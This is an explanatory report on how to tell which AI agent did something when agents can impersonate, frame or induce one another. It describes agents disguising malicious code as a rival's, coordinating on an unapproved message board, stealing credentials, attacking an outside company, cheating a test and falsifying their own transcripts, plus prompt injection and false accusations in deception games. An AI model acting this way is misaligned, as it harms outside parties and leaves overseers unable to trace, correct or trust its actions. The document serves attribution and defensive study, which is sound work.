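# Attributing actions to the right AI agent when agents can frame each other

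## What does it mean to say which AI agent did something?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works on a task by taking actions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) distinguishes agents by their ability to take in information from their surroundings, keep track of a task over many turns, plan sequences of steps, and change things through software tools or messages to other agents. Companies use agents, often many at a time, to write code and run servers. These agents work in a shared environment, meaning machines, accounts, files or message channels that several of them can read or change.

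Sharing makes it hard to establish afterwards which agent did what. Attribution is the finding, with a stated confidence, that a particular agent performed a particular act. It helps the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agents and must answer for them, to stop the right agent and repair the right fault. Attribution can fail even when no agent is deceitful. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent A that hands a task to an agent B. B runs a third-party add-on, which queries an outside service and gets sensitive data back. The log shows B's call to the service, but not that A started the task.

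Deceit makes attribution harder. Suppose a company runs three agents, A, B and C, which all deploy code to one server under a single service account (an account that belongs to software rather than a person). One night a script deletes the production database, which customers depend on. The server's log shows that the service account ran the script, and the script's first line names B as its author.

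### Five answers to one question

"Which agent did it?" can ask for several things, and the company already has firm answers to most of them.

| Attribution to | What the finding names | The deleted database |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The trained system that agents run on | All three agents run the same model |
| An agent instance | One running copy of the model, with its own context, tools and task | A, B or C |
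| An account or handle | The name under which the act appears in the records | The shared service account |
| The holder of a key | Whoever could present the password, token or key | All three agents, and anyone who copied the password |
| An operator | The person or organisation that runs the agents | The company |

The company most wants to know which instance acted, but that is the one thing it can't tell from the records. Investigators also attribute cyberattacks at several levels, from the machine to the person at the keyboard to the state behind that person.

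In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack showed that identifying the agents' operator is different from identifying the instances involved. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so for a time even the operator was in doubt. Saying that OpenAI's agents did it was correct however many instances took part, but counting the instances took longer. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people first believed that one or two agents were involved, and an outside investigation put the number that attacked directly at about 700.

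A login also doesn't establish which agent acted, because a credential (a password, token or key that a system accepts as proof of identity) works for anyone who has it. According to a timeline from OpenAI, on July 10 one agent reconstructed 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials with write access, checked them and shared them. A login with one of these would point to the credential's owner, who had no part in the attack, though it could have come from any agent that received a copy.

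The level matters because the remedy depends on it. If the fault lies in the model, every instance is suspect, including those that never accessed the server. If one instance read a misleading document, the operator can stop that instance and remove the document. If a password leaked, the operator needs to change it, and stopping B would not help.

Even the term "instance" is less precise than it sounds, because long-running agents take over unfinished work from one another and resume their own work after compaction. In compaction, software condenses a long history so that the session can continue. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) treat both as normal for agents in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. The B that answers questions in the morning may know what happened overnight only from a summary.

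### Framing and its neighbours

Framing an agent means making evidence point to it when it did not do the act, or did it only because another agent induced it. If agent A ran the script and typed agent B's name into the first line, A framed B.

Concealment means hiding the act. If A had erased the script and the log entry, the company would have no suspect, whereas framing gives it the wrong one. An agent can easily combine the two, since people tend to stop searching once they have a plausible culprit. In collusion, several agents carry out the act together. METR (2026), a research institute that investigated the Hugging Face attack, described agents coordinating it on a shared message board that nobody had approved. Naming only one attacker would be accurate but badly incomplete.

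Honest mistaken identity is the hardest case to tell from framing. Suppose B wrote the script weeks ago to clear a test database, and A found it in the shared repository and ran it on the wrong server without changing the first line. The script would be identical to one that A had doctored, but its provenance, the recorded history of where a piece of data or an action came from, would differ. The Hugging Face incident also involved a misleading label. According to the blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an unknown third party had deployed test software under the name of an existing project, CyberGym, although the software exposed an endpoint that the real CyberGym does not provide. On July 30, Hugging Face corrected its account of third parties' involvement. Whether such a label is a mistake or a deliberate attempt to mislead depends on who chose it and why, which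 can't be determined from the label alone.

An agent can be framed in five ways. The simplest is impersonation, which means acting under another agent's name, handle or credential. This can happen by accident, as when two agents load the same configuration file. A shared service account also makes it easy, because the server doesn't check which agent is logging in. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) lists spoofed agent identities among the serious risks to organisations that use agents.

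An agent can plant traces without stealing a credential, by leaving signs that people associate with another agent, such as a name in a header, a habit of commenting code, or a favourite tool. An operation that carries planted signs of a different actor is a false flag. B's name in the script could be a planted sign, and A would have needed only a single line of text to add it.

In induced action, A gives B instructions or false information that lead B to act, so the evidence against B is genuine. For example, A might leave a note in a shared file saying that the production database is an obsolete copy due for removal. B then deletes the database, and every log correctly shows that B did it. The general technique is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads as data. A slower version, memory poisoning, corrupts what an agent stores and acts on later.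 Chhabra and colleagues cite tests by Lupinacci and colleagues in which 94.4% of leading agents were vulnerable to prompt injection and all were vulnerable to exploits of the trust between agents. Those were 2025 systems, so the exact rates are out of date, but agents that work together still have to act on one another's messages, which leaves them open to this kind of manipulation.

False testimony is a wrong account of who did what, whether it comes from the culprit, a bystander or the accused. The accused matters more than one might expect, because agents can act on false accusations against themselves. Mao and colleagues built 365 tasks in which an agent's work was verifiably correct, but the agent later received a message blaming that work for a failure. The agent could not access the facts that would have cleared it, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.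 Across 14 models, the false accusation led agents to damage correct work in up to 60.06% of runs. In one case, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's certificate setting. The agent recognised that removing the setting would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway and caused an outage.

Weaker models in these tests tended to accept the blame and act on it, while stronger ones often did the damage after finding that the evidence was in their favour. A confession from B would therefore be weak evidence that B deleted the database. The tests didn't cover that exact situation, though. The agents were accused over work they had done or inherited, and confessing to an unrelated agent's act goes further than accepting blame for that work. But an accused agent that tries to "fix" things also leaves new traces that are authentically its own.

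The last method is to alter the records. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the agents in the OpenAI incident had found ways to "spoof, edit or delete" their own transcripts, the running records of their messages and actions. Tampering with one's own transcript is primarily concealment, but it becomes framing when the altered record implicates someone else.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

Operators trying to close these routes use three tools. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find another file with the same hash. If the company recorded the script's hash when the script arrived on the server, it can check whether anyone edited the first line afterwards. But the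 hash doesn't show who wrote the script, and an intruder who can replace both the script and the recorded hash can avoid a mismatch.

A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature on a given message, and anyone with the public key can check it. If A, B and C each had their own key and the server refused unsigned scripts, typing B's name would no longer be enough to pass as B. But a signature proves only that somebody used the key. *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting* (Künnemann, Garg and Backes, 2021) describes a trusted monitor that carries out only signed requests and records who signed them, without checking their content. Under the rules, one party, A, must get a second party, B, to sign special actions as well, but the monitor does not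 enforce this. In the paper's example, B gives its key to A, and A signs a forbidden action twice, once with each key. The monitor records two signers. This is fair because both broke the rules and the attack, as A carried it out, relied on both. If A had stolen B's key, the record would look the same, but B would be innocent.

A log is a record of events in order, normally with a time, an account and an action. Nian and colleagues prove that if a log's format lacks a field that a question depends on, the question cannot be answered from the log, however many events it holds. The company's server records the account but has no field for the instance, so its log cannot show which instance acted. A tamper-evident log is built so that later changes or deletions can be detected, usually by chaining entries together with hashes. This protects entries only after they are written, so an entry that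 was misleading when the server wrote it stays misleading.

### Protecting the innocent and finding the guilty

Two properties from cryptography define a good attribution system. Non-frameability means that the other parties cannot make an honest party look guilty, even if they all conspire. With completeness of blame, the system always identifies at least one guilty party when something goes wrong.

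*Foundations of Group Signatures* (Bellare, Shi and Zhang, 2004; shorter conference version, 2005) gives the standard formal treatment of non-frameability. In a group signature scheme, a member signs on behalf of the group, and outsiders can verify that some member signed without learning which. An official called the issuer admits members. Another, called the opener, can reveal the signer and must supply a proof that anyone can check. The company's service account resembles a group signature scheme with no opener, because anyone can see that a member acted but has no way to find out which one.

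*On the Security of Dynamic Group Signatures*, by Sakai, Schuldt and colleagues, defines non-frameability as a contest. The attacker receives the secret keys of both officials, may corrupt other members, and may have the intended victim sign other messages. To win, the attacker must produce a message, a valid signature on it, and an acceptable proof naming the victim as signer. The scheme is non-frameable if the chance of winning is negligible. The attacker may not take the victim's secret keys or get the victim to sign that message. These two exclusions are serious limitations for agents, because the first covers stolen credentials and the second covers induced action. A scheme can be provably non-frameable under this definition and still leave B exposed to both.

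The model also requires traceability, which means that conspiring members cannot produce a valid signature that the opener is unable to trace to a signer. Sakai and colleagues found that even with both requirements, the model did not stop a dishonest member from forging a proof that he had produced someone else's signature. In one use of such a forgery, which they call "proxy confession", the real signer gets another member to claim the signature and take the blame, by request or intimidation. Non-frameability still holds, because no honest party is harmed. They showed that the most efficient scheme of the time allowed such forgeries, and repaired it.

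The usual starting point for defining blame in general is *Accountability* (Küsters, Truderung and Vogt, 2010), which applies its definition to contract signing, voting and auctions. A judge looks at a run of a protocol and issues a verdict. The verdict must be fair, meaning that everyone it names really did break the rules. It must also be complete, as measured against a policy, written for each use, that lists who ought to be blamed in which case. Requiring the judge to name every rule-breaker would be a problem because parties can break rules invisibly or harmlessly. Künnemann and colleagues quote an earlier group of researchers who conceded that, in their own model, the only auditor that can be complete is one that blames everybody who could have been dishonest.

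That auditor is at one extreme. A system can be trivially complete by accusing everybody, or trivially non-frameable by never accusing anybody. The company with the deleted database has to settle somewhere in between. If it names nobody, no innocent agent is blamed, but the culprit keeps its access. Naming B singles out one agent, but the wrong one if the first line was planted. If no outsider had the password, stopping all three agents stops the culprit, along with two agents that did nothing.

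A verdict can keep both properties on weak evidence by claiming less. Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022), in *AUC*, write verdicts as logical formulas. "A misbehaved or B misbehaved or C misbehaved" is a fair verdict as long as at least one of them did, and it blames no honest party outright. They rank such a verdict as a weaker level of accountability than one that names an individual. An operator can thus avoid a false verdict by accepting a less precise one, and needs better evidence to be more precise.

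Sometimes the evidence cannot show which party is responsible. Künnemann and colleagues give an example they call "Whodunit". One party sends a value to another, both report the value to a trusted third party, and the reports disagree. Either the sender lied about what it sent, or the receiver lied to blame the sender. The third party sees the same two reports in both cases, so no rule for judging them can be right in both. The same problem arises if A reports that B told it to run the script and B reports sending no such message. Requiring signed messages might resolve this, because A would then have to produce B's signature.

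In the second, more difficult example from Künnemann and colleagues, B privately sends A the word "go", and A attacks. To anyone who cannot see the message, this looks the same as A acting alone, so A can always claim, truthfully or not, that B provoked it. They use this to show that wherever misbehaving parties can communicate privately, no nontrivial protocol can always identify everyone who caused the harm. It helps that an operator that owns the machines can watch more of the traffic than a website can watch of its visitors, but this did not prevent an unsanctioned message board at OpenAI.

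A weaker guarantee is still possible if the judge accepts the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In the protocols that qualify, everyone named did break the rules, and at least one party is named whenever something goes wrong. Under one definition of "simplest", the verdict includes at least one member of each group that acted together, and Künnemann and colleagues expect that member to have a reason to give more information about the rest. This is plausible for human participants facing a penalty. If the participants are agents that accept false accusations under pressure, an operator would need to check the named member's information against records that no agent could have written.

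## Have AI agents disguised their actions as another agent's?

AI agents have disguised their actions as another agent's, at least to mislead each other. In a 2026 experiment, agents passed off their own programs and malicious code as a rival's. In games that reward lying, guilty agents regularly accuse innocent ones. But none of the experiments shows an agent planting evidence to make a human overseer blame another agent.

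### A turf war on one server

The clearest case of disguise comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which describes an experiment based on behaviour Anthropic had seen in real use. Anthropic started three instances of one of its Claude models and told each to rewrite the same backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, in a new programming language. Each instance got a different language, so they couldn't all succeed, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

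Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, although those agents were following their own instructions. The agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and deployed malicious code disguised as another agent's. One instance of Opus 4.6, which was working in Rust, planned to make its program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's automatic checks would leave it alone. The instance called this "camouflage". An instance of Opus 4.8 gave a hostile script a name that suggested routine system maintenance, which hides the culprit without implicating another agent.

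The Rust agent impersonated a rival to keep its program running, not to shift blame. Disguising malicious code as another agent's is more serious. It counts as framing, because a person who later inspected the server and trusted the label would blame the wrong instance. But Anthropic quotes no agent planning for what a human investigator would conclude. It also gives examples of disguise but no rate, so the study doesn't show whether disguise was common.

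Anthropic counted how the conflicts ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to take part, and by truce if all agreed on how to end the conflict, such as by standing down. The rest stayed unsettled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unsettled. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

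An episode can count as a truce even if it included sabotage, so the 98% doesn't measure how often the agents behaved well. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce.

Many of the truces came with confessions. Agents apologised in text files or in notes attached to code changes, removed their malicious code, and asked for a human to step in. An instance of Opus 4.8 wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a hidden background program. Such a note would help an operator, but agents sometimes accept blame they don't deserve, and an agent that removes its malicious code may also delete the evidence that would confirm its confession.

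Misleading labels can also arise by coincidence. In another experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents running the same model at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch, a separate line of work on shared code. When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction, several gave their first story the same title. If agent A's work appears under a name that agent B normally uses, A may have picked the name independently.

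Agents have also acted under each other's accounts without a staged conflict. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes tests of Mythos 5 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Instances of the model used accounts that other agents had created on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and coordinated across test runs that were meant to be separate. Using another agent's account is impersonation, but Anderson presents the incident as unsanctioned cooperation and mentions no attempt to shift blame.

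### Human impostors and a false charge of theft

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied agents that interacted with people, unlike the agents in the turf war, which had only each other to mislead. In February 2026 they set up six agents, four running the model Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email, accounts on the chat service Discord, and shell access, which let them run commands on their own machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The team wanted to find out which failures were possible, so the study reports individual cases rather than failure rates.

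In the paper's main cases of identity spoofing, the impostor was a human. One researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of agent Ash's owner. Ash had already refused this person's requests in one channel, and it refused again there because it noticed that the user ID was the same. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the researcher as Chris. It then deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the researcher administrative access. Logs would correctly show that Ash deleted the files, but an investigator would need the user ID to identify the impostor.

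After the two weeks, a researcher used the same trick to spread a damaging claim. Posing as Chris, she told Ash that a named person was planning violence, which a human had made up, and asked it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its whole contact list and others, contacting at least 52 agents according to the session's log. In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow rules stored in a document that the researcher could edit. The researcher then added a list of banned members with invented offences, and Ash removed people from the Discord server because of it. In both cases, Ash carried out the actions, but humans induced them.

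In one case, an agent did make a damaging claim about another agent. A researcher had told Ash a fictional password and asked it to keep the secret. She later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it wiped its local email setup instead. It then described what had happened on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The next day the team heard that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for "credential theft". The charge was false, because the researcher had shared the password herself and asked for the deletion. The email provider also still had a copy of the email. But Shapira and colleagues report no sign that the accuser had anything to hide, and it may have misunderstood Ash's post.

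Agents can be wrong even about their own actions. Flux, another of the six, read its own messages in a shared channel and thought a second copy of itself had written them. It began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's, and took about six minutes to clear up the confusion. If an operator had asked Flux during those minutes who wrote the messages, it might have named an agent that did not exist.

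A researcher asked Ash to send an email with a forged sender address, the closest the study came to asking an agent to impersonate someone. Ash refused, and kept refusing when the researcher called it a harmless exercise. This shows only how one agent responded to one kind of request, and the agents in Anthropic's turf war used disguise without being asked.

### Accusing the innocent in games

False accusation is much better documented than disguise because researchers have studied AI agents playing social deduction games. In games such as Among Us and Werewolf, a few players secretly have the role of killing the others, who try to identify them through discussion and voting. The researchers know every player's role, so they can tell a lie from an honest mistake far more easily than someone investigating a real incident.

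An early example is *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), in which OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 played a game with one killer. After each murder, the survivors talked and voted on whom to banish. Killers often denied the crime and accused others. One killer, named by an eyewitness, said the witness was trying to frame her. An innocent agent that had been framed would say much the same, so the claim alone can't show who is guilty.

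Eyewitnesses sometimes voted less accurately after talking to the killer. Those running on GPT-3 Curie, a small model even then, voted for the killer 82% of the time without discussion and 70% of the time after it. Eyewitnesses running on GPT-3.5 always voted correctly. Discussion still helped the group, because players who had seen nothing could learn from those who had. It raised the share of Curie games in which the players banished the killer from 33% to 55%.

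Few later studies report how often players vote out someone innocent. Many report who won, which is a poor substitute because a player can win these games in ways that have little to do with blaming others. In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu ran 90,720 rounds of a word game in which impostors won between 27.8% and 69.0% of the time, depending on the model. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games in a Werewolf contest run by the startup Foaster.ai. Mirakhor (2026) analysed more than 8,700 games of Among Us across 21 model families and found that ratings based on wins reflected how well models detected impostors, but did not capture the impostors' deception at all.

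In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of Among Us inside the video game Minecraft, with two impostors and six crewmates, and used a language model to label the impostors' deceptions. Over 192 games, the impostors made 1,610 counter-accusations, more than eight per game, and gave 369 false eyewitness accounts. The crewmates won only seven games by voting out both impostors, though they won many others by finishing their tasks.

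In this game, accusing others seems to have helped the impostors only a little, and less than looking innocent did. On a scale where 0 means no link with winning and 1 a perfect link, counter-accusation scored 0.16 and false eyewitness testimony 0.06, while checking for witnesses before a kill scored 0.43. Ahn and colleagues also compared the three best and three worst impostors among 12 models. Both groups made between seven and eight counter-accusations per game, but the best pretended to do a crewmate's tasks 12.6 times per game, against 1.9 for the worst.

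An earlier experiment found far less outright lying. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-only games of Among Us with the model Llama 3.2. Of the statements they classed as deceptive, 91.2% were vague or evasive and only 2.2% were plainly false. Neither kind reliably predicted victory. Part of the gap probably comes from the models, since Llama 3.2 is older and weaker than those Ahn and colleagues used. The instructions also differed, because half of the impostor set-ups in Ahn and colleagues' 192 games included deception tactics with worked examples. The two teams also sorted statements differently, and Ahn and colleagues classed every counter-accusation as a falsehood.

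Whether a false accusation succeeds also depends on who hears it. Mao and colleagues studied the accused, while *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied bystanders. It used 1,224 messages from Werewolf games in which one player suspected or accused another. For each message, a model playing a villager first rated how likely each of the two players was to be a werewolf, then reported how the message changed its view, on a scale from −3 to +3. The model's trust in the accuser affected its response, but the accuser's actual role made almost no difference. When the model already trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the accused rose by an average of 0.94 if the accuser was a villager and 0.96 if the accuser was a werewolf.

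Directly accusing another player also protected the werewolf, lowering suspicion of it by 0.34 on average. But when models with at least 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) already distrusted the werewolf, its accusation made them slightly less suspicious of the target and more suspicious of the werewolf. Yang and colleagues tested only models whose weights anyone can download, up to 120 billion parameters. The leading closed models may be harder to fool, and Anthropic found that its newer models coped better with a lying source.

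The players' suspicions are a poor guide to guilt. In *WOLF* (2025), another Werewolf experiment, average suspicion was 53.3% for werewolves and 48–50% for innocent villagers. Villagers who hedged or held something back looked deceptive to the others. The werewolves won 70 of the 100 games. An operator would therefore learn little by asking a group of such agents to vote on the culprit.

Trusted agents can do the most damage. In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) secretly gave one member of the village team the goal of making it lose. The most harmful saboteur was the Seer, a player who can learn one other player's role each night. Disloyal Seers first earned trust with true findings, then fabricated evidence against innocent villagers. They lowered the village's win rate by up to 57 percentage points. The other players mostly failed to notice a saboteur, even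 when the researchers asked them to look for one. The equivalent in a company would be a monitoring agent whose reports about other agents everyone believes.

All of these are false accusations made in games where deception is a way to win, and Fauchard and colleagues told their saboteurs to undermine the team. Ahn and colleagues call what they measured "game-bounded behavioral deception". The games show that models can invent evidence against an innocent party and that other models often believe it. They don't measure how often an agent would invent such evidence at work, where its instructions don't call for it.

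### Would an agent frame another to a human?

A direct test would need an agent that had done some damage, another agent it could blame, and a human who had to decide which was responsible. None of these experiments combined all three, so the lack of observed cases is weak evidence that agents wouldn't frame each other. OpenAI's agents found ways to falsify their own transcripts, but this is evidence of concealment rather than framing.

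The Werewolf saboteurs suggest that such a test should examine agents' private reasoning. Fauchard and colleagues compared what players said in public with the private reasoning they wrote before speaking. The public statements of loyal and disloyal players were hard to tell apart. The private reasoning fell into distinct groups according to the player's goal, except that self-interested werewolves resembled loyal ones. A human would therefore have had a better chance of identifying the saboteurs by reading the private reasoning than by reading only the messages, which were all the other players could see.

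Future training could also give agents a motive to disguise who did what. According to Anderson, if developers rewarded each agent in a team for how much it seemed to have contributed, agents would gain by claiming credit for others' work or by obscuring their own contributions so that others couldn't claim them. This is a prediction, not a finding, and it concerns credit rather than blame. But an agent that learned to mislead its graders about credit would have much of the skill it needs to mislead them about who caused harm.

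## How well could investigators tell the agents apart in the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

Investigators traced 99 of the 100 messages they sampled to a particular agent, although any agent could put any name on its messages. They did this by searching the agents' transcripts, which had gaps and some false entries.

### What the agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. Some tasks were probably impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. On July 8, agents discovered that they could leave each other messages on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*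 (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in these messages were among those 198.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had got by cheating. Most hoped to learn how the scorer worked from Hugging Face's data.

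The figure of 700 is a rough count. A language model produced it by searching the transcripts for signs of participation, and the count includes supporting work such as looking online for exposed Hugging Face credentials. Some of the 700 may therefore never have reached Hugging Face's servers.

### Finding the operator

Hugging Face began its investigation with no suspect. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know which model powered it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

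The two companies connected their investigations by matching evidence. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to its agents' activity, and on July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. When OpenAI told Hugging Face, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison writes that this was when OpenAI realised both companies were looking at one incident. OpenAI writes more cautiously in its technical report that the match made a single incident possible. Two attackers can hold the same stolen credential, so it helped that Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account.

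These traces identified the operator but not the individual agent instances. Knowing which model an agent used wouldn't have helped much either, because about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Names that anyone could write

Investigators couldn't tell the agents apart by their logins. Until early July, OpenAI gave many of its research agents the same Artifactory credential. It stopped after agents used the credential to gain administrator access, but the board that agents built on July 8 required no login. OpenAI lists "insufficient attribution" of a model's network actions among the risks that its controls were supposed to address.

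Agents therefore identified themselves by handles, which they chose and typed into their messages. Many based their handle on their task, so agents with the same task had similar names, such as 23619B, 23619E and 23619F. The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, and a second agent with the same task deliberately chose a different ending when it arrived. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a joint project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name.

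The names mattered because agents acted on each other's orders. They used words such as HOLD, GO and VETO to control shared work. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because it doubted that it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted GO and set a six-minute deadline. A false name on an order like that could lead an agent to obey an impostor.

A false name did cause trouble at about 07:00 UTC on July 13. An agent posted that it had "accidentally impersonated" another agent because it had confused their handles, and that its message had triggered an action in the other agent's name. Another agent suspected malice, reasoning that the board was "unauthenticated" and that "names can be posted by anyone". The only evidence that the impersonation was accidental is the first agent's apology, which a deliberate impostor could also have written.

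Outside the board, at least one agent deliberately used a false identity. It wanted access to a restricted dataset on Hugging Face, and chose one stolen token over another because the account behind it looked more established. The request would have appeared to come from an uninvolved user. The agent was trying to get approval, not to shift blame onto that user.

### Signatures with no starting point

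After the July 13 mix-up, an agent called CDA23, which was coordinating others that day, posted a public key next to its handle and a signed message announcing that future GO orders would need a signature. Other agents copied the idea, and at least 19 had posted keys within about two and a half hours. By the end of the day they had signed 429 messages, 90 of them with CDA23's key. Three agents signed only one message each.

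The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files, so agents signed fewer than 1% of them. The signing scheme also came too late to help identify the attack's leaders. Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and the 11 agents that the investigators' software ranked as the main coordinators had all stopped running by early July 12.

A signature could show that two messages were signed with the same key, but nothing tied the first key posted under a handle to the right agent. The scheme had no root of trust, meaning an authority or earlier record that everyone accepts as the starting point for checking identities. If agent A had posted a key under agent B's handle before B posted one, A could have signed orders as B, and B's own messages would have looked like forgeries.

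Some agents checked signatures properly. One verified CDA23's first signed message and two later ones before announcing that it approved the plan. Another agent considered verifying a message that appeared to come from an agent called FreshX, but seems to have skipped the check. It acted on the message and reported that it had done so "per SIGNED" authorisation. An impostor could have fooled that agent by attaching an invalid signature.

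Wijk and colleagues never found a transcript from the agent that set up the scheme. The first batch that OpenAI gave them didn't include one, and they had no time to look for one in a later, larger batch. So they can't say which run of the model was the agent that did the most to prove its identity on the board.

Signatures were also unreliable at OpenAI that morning. According to OpenAI, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its access tokens and forged administrator credentials, which Artifactory accepted.

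### Tracing messages to the agents that wrote them

The reconstruction began with a copy of the board, which contained about 20 million entries. Of these, 1.2 million began with "zz", a prefix that agents used to make their messages appear first in a list. Most of these entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. Wijk and colleagues identified about 6,000 files among the entries and could decode about 4,500 of them. They also identified the 63,000 or so individual messages.

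To find which agent wrote a message, the investigators searched the transcripts for the action that had posted it, so they didn't have to rely on the message's handle. If a message carried agent B's name but the command that posted it appeared in agent A's transcript, they would know that A wrote it.

The method works only if the right transcript is in the set, and at first it usually wasn't. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a random sample of 100 messages, Wijk and colleagues found 15 about the Hugging Face attack and could trace only three. OpenAI searched more closely and traced six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them.

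OpenAI responded with a larger set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. It selected these with a text search for the board's address, so an agent's role in the attack no longer affected whether its transcript was included. The investigators drew another 100 messages, and this time they found the exact action behind 93. For six more, they found a likely author but no exact action. They could not find the author of the last one.

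The investigators concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. The 95% figure is a reasonable best estimate but not a firm minimum. Even if 5% of all messages came from outside the set, a random sample of 100 could include only one of them by chance.

The six partial matches are also weaker than the 93. Three of those messages came after the agent's transcript ended, so the investigators relied on clues such as the agent's name and what the message said, both of which an impostor could have copied.

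Two more came from a single agent whose container, the isolated computer it worked on, had reset. The reset erased the agent's recent memory and part of its transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. The agent later noticed messages under its name that it didn't remember sending, so it could have honestly denied sending them and still been wrong.

The investigators were at first unsure whether each handle belonged to one agent throughout. Once they had the larger set, they could trace virtually any message, and they became more confident that a handle usually meant the same agent. They still found cases of mistaken identity but don't report how many. These agents mostly wanted to help each other, so they had little reason to steal one another's names. Handles would be less reliable among agents that were trying to shift blame.

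Using both transcripts and handles, the investigators could name the agents behind the main steps of the attack. An agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials and, a day later, a way to extract files from a Hugging Face server. Another, JAN183411, was the first to run commands there. It was harder to tell who had told an agent to act. Wijk and colleagues think that 38148c probably began its search on the orders of an agent called MARB051, but they infer this from a remark about reporting back that 38148c made in its reasoning.

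They tested the tracing only on messages. They report no similar test for actions on Hugging Face's servers, so the 93% doesn't measure how reliably they could match each step of the break-in to an agent.

### Working out when each agent acted

Investigators also need to know the order of events, because when two agents use the same trick, the later one may have copied it from the earlier one. But the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each agent, with no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct those timestamps within its limits on time and computing power.

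Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent saw the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. They estimated the times of the steps in between by assuming that every step took equally long. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 40 and 10:10 at step 60, they would date step 45 to 10:02:30.

The investigators checked the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the others. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. The test made the method look more accurate than it was, because known times tended to come in clusters, where estimating is easy.

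OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. In ten cases, an agent had seen the time, and the investigators had dated the action correctly to within seconds. They had estimated the other ten times, and those estimates were correct to within a few minutes.

Wijk and colleagues' timestamps are accurate enough to order most events that were an hour apart, but often not two actions within the same few minutes. It is therefore unclear in some cases which agent discovered a technique first. At least three agents seem to have discovered one technique before the agent that made it popular, but Wijk and colleagues note that the timestamps could be wrong.

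### Gaps and false entries

Agents falsified some of the records of their own commands and results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, easily spotted tests. But their search missed some cases, including one by the agent that started the board, and they could not rule out subtler ones. The agents said they wanted to fool the automatic scorer, and they very rarely reasoned about hiding from people.

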